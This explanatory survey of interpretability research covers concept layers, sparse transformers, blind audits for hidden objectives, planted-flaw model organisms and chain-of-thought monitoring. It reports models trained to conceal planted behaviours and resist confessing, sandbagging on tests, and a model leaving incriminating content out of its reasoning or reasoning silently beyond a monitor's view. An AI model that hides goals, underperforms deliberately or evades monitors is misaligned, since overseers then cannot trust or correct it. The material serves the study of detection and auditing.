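H is a grid of numbers that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The method first updates the part of the network that predicts concepts. This changes the inputs to the part that uses those concepts, so the method updates that part next. A similar calculation can delete a concept, for example because it is discriminatory. The formula is an approximation around the existing weights, so it should be most reliable for small corrections.

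### When a concept carries more than its name

A bottleneck is only informative if its numbers measure the concepts they are labeled with, and a high score on the final task doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an ordinary network computes an output score of 0.5a + b from features a and b, as it does for "hot" in the kettle example. We could insert two arbitrary "concepts", a + b and a − b, and give them weights of 0.75 and −0.25. The score would then be 0.75(a + b) − 0.25(a − b) = 0.5a + b, the same as before for every input. Someone could label these two numbers "beak" and "feet" without changing the model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a large enough concept layer with random weights can also preserve accuracy in real image classifiers.

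Training on concept labels rules out anything so crude, but a milder version called leakage remains. A concept's strength can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network can use small differences in it to pass on other information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Turning "sports" down would then also change the information about gender that the network passes on, which the concept's name doesn't suggest. The model's designer could correctly predict how changing the concept's strength affects the output and still be wrong about why.

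A related weakness is that a concept explains little when it nearly repeats the answer. Shi and colleagues' model labelled a picture "barbershop" mainly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign. They fixed the mistake by deleting the concept's link to the answer.

### A concept layer in a language model

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and no list of them can be complete. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), a release announcement from February, Guide Labs introduced a model with 8 billion weights and promised that users could trace anything it generates to concepts they understand. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, explain in their technical paper that they first collected over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. They then trained a labelling model to mark which concepts appeared in each passage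 of the training data, which totalled more than a trillion tokens.

Just before the output weights, Steerling splits its final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by its strength. The second, u, is the same kind of sum for three times as many unnamed concepts, and training determines what they represent. The third, ε, is the remainder. The network computes word scores by multiplying h by the output weights, so each score also splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the remainder.

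The sum is exact because ε is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts, so it would be exact even if the named concepts meant nothing. It therefore doesn't show how much of each prediction comes from the named concepts, which is what matters, and neither does Madsen and colleagues' main measure. That measure puts the share from concepts at 0.876, but it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. A model that got one unit of a score from named concepts, six from unnamed ones and one from ε would reach 0.875. The researchers could have forced the measure to 1 by removing ε, but they kept ε because removing it made the model much worse in small trials.

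To limit leakage, the designers often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones early in training, which leaves no room for extra information. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. The overlap still rose late in the main training run. An extra stage of training reduced their measure of it from 1.91 to 1.55, but teaching the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.86.

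It is hard to tell how much the design reduces the model's ability. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent, but each had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of tests, compared with 55.4 for Llama 3 8B. Nobody trained an otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model without the concept layer, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the design from that of less training. Madsen and colleagues compared families of smaller models trained with and without the layer, and found that it reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as the models grew. The concepts also came to match their names better, mainly as the models trained on more text.

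Building readable concepts into the model did not automatically make them good controls. Steering should have been the design's main advantage, because the model computes with each concept's direction and nobody has to estimate it afterwards. But when Madsen and colleagues added these directions after the main training run, the text got noticeably worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. On a combined score for concept and quality, steering got 1.02 out of 2, compared with 1.16 for naming the concept in the prompt. The main training had not included added directions, so the model had not learned to respond well to them. The researchers then trained it in four short phases, adding directions and rewarding the right response, and the steering score rose to 1.15.

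Steerling did worse in an outside test. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave it 400 patient cases, some needing urgent care, and adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. On the cases that doctors had written for the study, their best setting made Steerling catch 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed, but also miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Adjusting random concepts had about the same effect.

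Steering had little chance to help in this test, though. Before steering, Steerling flagged 35 per cent of the hazards and 30 per cent of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. In such a model, almost any disturbance would correct some answers and make others wrong. The result is good evidence against using Steerling to sort patients, but weaker evidence about concept layers in a model that is competent at the task.

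### Clearer neurons and hidden ones

Other designs don't name any concepts in advance. They change the network so that training is more likely to produce units a person can read. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the simple function in a transformer's neuron layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all the neurons' sums in a layer. If two neurons have sums of 4 and 1, softmax gives 0.95 and 0.05, so the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05. If both sums are 2, each output is only 1. The function therefore keeps most of a single strong neuron's activation but shrinks a pattern spread across several neurons.

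People who didn't know which model a neuron came from could quickly explain 60 per cent of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary ones. But the SoLU models performed like models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers fixed this by rescaling each layer's output, which left the neurons just as clear. Rescaling also enlarges faint patterns whenever no neuron is strongly active, and the researchers suspected that these patterns represented other concepts, which would be even harder to find than before. If so, someone who examined only the clear neurons could easily think they understood the whole layer when they didn't.

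### Transformers with very few connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers restrict the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily mix unrelated concepts.

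They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze every other unit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance became much worse when they removed only the circuit. This partly answers the worry about SoLU, because a hidden second copy of the procedure would have kept the model working.

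One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has just 12 units and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first neuron layer produces a positive signal for either kind of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head searches the earlier text for the first signal and copies the second signal from wherever it finds it.
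3. If the copied number is positive, it makes a double mark more likely, and if it is negative, a single one.

Suppose the head's matching score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at three other positions. Softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98 per cent. If the second signal is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head copies 0.98 or −0.98, so the two marks are easy to tell apart.

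Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, which few people would have predicted from its behaviour alone. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the model to use two closing brackets where one was needed.

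This is unusually strong evidence of understanding, because the explanation predicted a failure. But explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team picked three tasks that looked simple. The units they interpreted in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough that someone might be able to follow them without knowing the task. Those in the bracket circuit have 283, and parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217.

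The bigger obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its ability and made its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this as a challenge in November.

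A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. These weights and the zeros, which need no explanation, together make up a large share of a sparse model's weights.

Sparse models may be more useful as guides to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with small translators that convert activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark rather than a double one. A second edit, to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest building such a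 guide for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

### The same picture from two different networks

Weight sparsity limits what gradient descent can build, but gradient descent still has to find the structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) argue that how a network is found can matter as much as what it does. Two networks can give identical outputs even though one is well organised internally and the other is disorganised.

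Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site produced mutated versions of the networks behind them. The researchers put these networks into a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train new networks of the same form to draw the same pictures. Every neuron has a value at every point, so the researchers could display each neuron's values as an image.

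In the network that people had bred to draw a skull, single weights controlled meaningful features. Changing one opened the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patchworks, and changing a weight tended to distort several parts of the skull at once. No one could have found this difference by testing the output alone. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network builds one regularity, such as symmetry, out of separate pieces, and entangled because unrelated features share the same weights.

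The extension to large models is a hypothesis, and there are good reasons for caution. A network that has to reproduce only one skull gains nothing from a reusable concept of a mouth, but a language model is trained on millions of sentences that mention mouths, so sharing one concept among them lowers its error. The comparison also changes more than the search algorithm. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, and they may have preferred images that produced interesting variations, which would favour networks where small changes have meaningful effects. People cannot breed a language model by hand in this way.

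Large trained networks provide evidence of both shared structure and patchworks. The swap from France to China changed four answers at once, which suggests a shared concept, while the Spanish swap showed one fact reaching the output by separate routes. Gradient descent also produced Cammarata's readable image neurons, so it doesn't always produce patchworks. The skulls show that a network can be disordered inside and still produce a perfect output, but they don't show how common this is in models with varied training data.

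### Rehearsing edits during training

Designers can also make ease of editing part of the training signal. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, call their version Edit-Ready Training. At each training step, it makes a temporary edit that should move one concept, such as a species of bird, from class y to class t. The edit changes only the final layer's weights W:

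W′ = W + β(eₜ − eᵧ)dᵀ

Here d picks out the features that best distinguish the chosen species from other images, and β sets the size of the edit. The middle term adds βd to the weights for the new class and subtracts it from the weights for the old one.

Suppose one feature averages 3 on pictures of the species and 1 on pictures of other birds, and the old class leads the new one by 2 points on pictures of the species. With β = 0.5, the edit shifts the gap on those pictures by 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 points, so the new class leads by 1. The edit also shifts the gap for other birds by 1 point, which misclassifies any bird for which the old class led by less than that. If the feature were zero for other birds, their scores would not change.

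Training encourages such features. It measures the edited network's errors on new pictures of the species and on everything else, then uses back-propagation to adjust all the original weights so that this kind of edit would work better. Finally, it discards the temporary edit.

Ropinski and Kranz had language models edit the finished image classifiers. The language models could inspect and change weights but not use gradients. Each edit's score was the share of targeted images it corrected minus the share of other images it spoiled. The average score rose from 0.63 with standard training to 0.74 when GPT-6 Astra was the editor, and from 0.60 to 0.72 when Claude Opus 5.5 was. An older method that rehearses gradient steps reached 0.71 and 0.68, and its difference from the newer results could be due to chance.

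Rehearsal helped most where standard networks were hard to edit. On one set of bird pictures, it raised Opus's score from 0.33 to 0.76. On four of the nine combinations of task and network, the average gain was close to zero. In the bird network where the researchers compared edit sizes, Opus's changes to the final weights were only about a fifth as large after rehearsal.

The edits still lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, whichever method had been used to train the network. Nearly all of them also changed the final layer, where each class already has its own labelled row of weights. The middle layers of a language model have no such labels, and rehearsing edits to a concept there may be much harder. When Ropinski and Kranz also rehearsed edits to an earlier layer, Opus scored no better.

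## How much inspection can establish about a whole model

Researchers have found neurons for Texas in Llama, signs of a planted goal through the Jacobian lens, and the word "fake" in the activations of a model that was planting a bug. One good example like these can prove that something is present in a model. But a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know that it contains nothing of a certain kind, and the strength of that conclusion depends on how well the model was searched.

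### Why absence is harder to show

Testing a model's behaviour gives a limited version of this assurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs of the email test. If it had a 1.7 per cent chance of doing so on each run, the probability of seeing no attempts would be about 5 per cent. So the test makes a higher rate unlikely, but only in that scenario. It can't rule out misbehaviour triggered by a phrase that no tester typed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning about the company's alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

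Inspection might get round this problem, because the weights already determine how a model would respond to every phrase, including those nobody has tested. But the inspection would have to cover nearly everything in the model, and current tools tend to miss parts that matter. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has room for one more direction and there are two candidate concepts, each with strength 1 whenever it occurs. One occurs in 1 token in 100, the other in 1 in 10 million. Leaving out the common one adds 0.01 to the average squared error, 100,000 times as much as leaving out the rare one. Training therefore favours the common concept, even if the rare one triggers a hidden behaviour.

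Even with a complete list of a model's parts, researchers would still have to examine how the parts combine. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 38 working years to inspect them all, which a large team could manage. But the neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and Nanda's objection about pointed objects and socks could apply to any of them. Researchers can't rely on search algorithms to cover the combinations either, because the hardness results for circuits mean that a quick search can miss a circuit that exists.

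Narrow claims are easier to support than claims about a whole model. Deeb and Roger's retraining test could show whether a model had really lost a set of facts, because they knew which facts to look for. Researchers can't run the same test for a hidden goal they haven't thought of.

### Blind audits

The most direct way to measure how well a search works is to hide something in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The company had given a model the goal of exploiting a grader's supposed biases, the same kind of goal that the Jacobian lens later detected. Four teams investigated. The three that found the goal had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

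The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The result is encouraging for inspection, but four teams are a small sample, and access to the training data may have mattered as much as access to the weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another game, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Access to the models' outputs alone was not enough.

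People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human players with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on fictional documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them further to stop them from disclosing it.

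The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
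| Many conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools reads the model's internals. Each relied on a second language model to write a large and varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than chat. They also helped mostly with models that had learned from documents, probably because a model that continues raw text tends to reproduce the kind of document it trained on.

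Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and had mild training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and slightly lowered success on models with tougher training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but did well in one case, where the auditor had to recognise a bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with two of the prompting tools.

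A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed a direction for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then investigated those faults. These failures depend partly on the auditor, which was Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

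How much reassurance would a clean audit give at these rates? Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal. If an audit would find such a goal 58 per cent of the time and never raises false alarms, then after finding nothing, the chance is:

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5 per cent

For the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the chance only to 8 per cent. Repeating the audit would help less than one might expect, because the auditor tends to miss the same behaviours each time. With chat alone, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

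Even this calculation is optimistic, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the auditor is told to find it. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report such a behaviour in a harmless model.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An audit benchmark is useful only if finding a planted flaw resembles finding one that arose in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model's representations. A flaw that developed gradually might be spread more widely across those representations.

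In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be detected. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

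Each tool's success varied greatly with the planting method, and the best method for one quirk or tool was often not the best for another. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into data from a late stage of the model's original training, often produced the least readable models. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally even harder to read. An auditor's success with the usual kind of planted flaw may therefore be weak evidence that the auditor can find flaws that a model picks up in other ways.

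Planting can also make a flaw harder to find than it should be. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some publicly released test models had lost much of their general ability. Across 19 versions of the models from the quirk experiments, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on a healthy one. To limit the damage, they propose moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

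new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A q of 1 keeps all of the new training and a q of 0 removes it, so the designer looks for a value that preserves the planted behaviour and most of the model's other abilities.

Because the bias can go either way, subtracting a fixed amount from the benchmark scores would not correct them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. There are a few successes with natural behaviours. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced an early Claude model's Russian replies to faulty training examples, but they had already seen the replies and knew there was something to explain.

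### Reasoning that models don't write down

Auditors often don't need to look inside a model, because current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring this text as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. If future models do more of their reasoning in activations, auditors will need tools that read the internals to recover some of the information the text now provides.

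This shift has begun. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

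One measure is the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a wider range of tasks, gives a figure of probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this is rough because Astra solved so many of the tasks. The same forecasters had earlier given 2028 as their median date for models to pass 7 minutes.

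Solving a problem silently is different from hiding something, but Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes. OpenAI found it less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When told to do badly on a test without being detected, it succeeded. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's tests found that recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

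### Looped models and the rumour about Astra

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses a looped, or recurrent-depth, design. A looped transformer sends each token through some or all of its layers several times, rather than once as an ordinary transformer does, which adds computation without adding weights.

The toy kettle model shows the effect. Its neuron layer turned the residual stream from (1.5, 0.5) into (2, 1), which gave "hot" a probability of 62 per cent. If the stream passes through that layer again, the neuron's sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so it adds another (0.5, 0.5) and the stream becomes (2.5, 1.5). "Hot" now scores 2.75 and "cold" 1.75, which raises the probability of "hot" to 73 per cent.

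Real looped models repeat much more than one layer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, and a version of ByteDance's Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. The number of layers a model applies limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it has to write a token. More passes raise that limit, so a looped model might need to write down fewer intermediate results. Anyone labelling its neurons would also have to check that each label holds on every pass.

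OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some looping, but points out that Pachocki's statement about depth would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

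Evidence from smaller models also gives little reason to blame loops. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave models questions with a hint, usually the right answer presented as the user's guess. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning admitted relying on it. Their score allows for questions the model could have answered anyway:

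score = F ÷ ((P₁ − P₀) / P₁), up to a maximum of 1

P₁ and P₀ are the shares of questions answered correctly with and without the hint, and F is the share of correct answers with the hint whose reasoning mentions using it. If a hint raises accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent, at least half of the correct answers given with the hint depend on it. If the reasoning mentions the hint's use in 30 per cent of those correct answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent.

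Researchers told a small Ouro model to conceal the hint it had been given, and ran it with its usual four passes and then with eight. With eight passes, its score fell from 78 to 42 per cent on logic questions, from 41 to 24 on science and from 54 to 44 on engineering, but showed no consistent decline on the other five tasks. Extra passes can therefore make a model less open about its reasoning in some circumstances. When the researchers compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no sign that looped models were generally harder to monitor. The comparison doesn't suggest that the looped design is the main problem, but it covered only small open models, which differed in their training as well as their architecture.

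### Faster readers

The same progress that lets models reason silently also makes them better at interpreting other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes agents that choose among probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools as an investigation develops. An agent can find a concept with a probe, turn the probe into a steering direction, and check whether the model uses the concept. AuditBench needed 896 audits for each tool, which would be impractical with human teams.

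More labour doesn't remove every obstacle. The survey also cites work in which activation oracles gave such agents no clear advantage. An agent can read incomplete evidence from a tool faster without learning what is missing. Still, reading is getting easier, and if Cammarata is right that larger networks have narrower neurons, there may be less to untangle in each unit as models grow. Better models could therefore become harder to monitor through their writing even as their internals become easier to study.

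### What would count as success

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of a model. Leo Gao, who co-led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended that aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants to explain a network's computation fully and faithfully enough to know how it would behave on inputs nobody has tried. He sees progress because circuits are getting simpler and passing stricter tests. The quotation-mark circuit is a good example, but it comes from a small model built to be readable. The main reason to pursue a complete account is that little else could support a broad claim that something is absent from a model.

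In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems with measurable results. They prefer to start with the simplest method that might work and turn to a more complicated one only if it does better. They worry that without such comparisons, researchers can spend years producing explanations that seem convincing but aren't useful. For them, a success might be a probe that catches misuse with less computation than a language model reading every conversation, or a steering method that shows how a model acts when it doesn't treat the situation as a test.

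AuditBench applies this standard, and so far prompting has done better on it than most tools that read internals. That is a reason to use prompting first, but a weaker method can still be worth adding if it catches flaws that prompting misses. Combining partial checks can make an undetected problem less likely, but it can't establish that a model has no undetected problems.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the ambitious goal is achievable. They compare neural networks to complex systems such as brains and the weather, which people can't understand by listing their parts. They argue that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of effort have produced little of practical use. They would rather start from patterns across many neurons and use these to monitor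 and control behaviour without first explaining each part.

The critics' argument is strongest against an explanation that one person could hold in mind. Engineers already maintain software that nobody knows in full by dividing it into pieces they can check separately, and AI agents could make this practical for far larger systems. But engineers design those pieces to be separable, which nobody did for the parts of a trained network. With the critics' preferred approach, a direction for deception can reveal deception of a familiar kind, but someone has to think of the concept before looking for it. A developer who relied on such directions would have to give up broad claims that a model has no flaws, and limit what the model could do if it had an undiscovered one.
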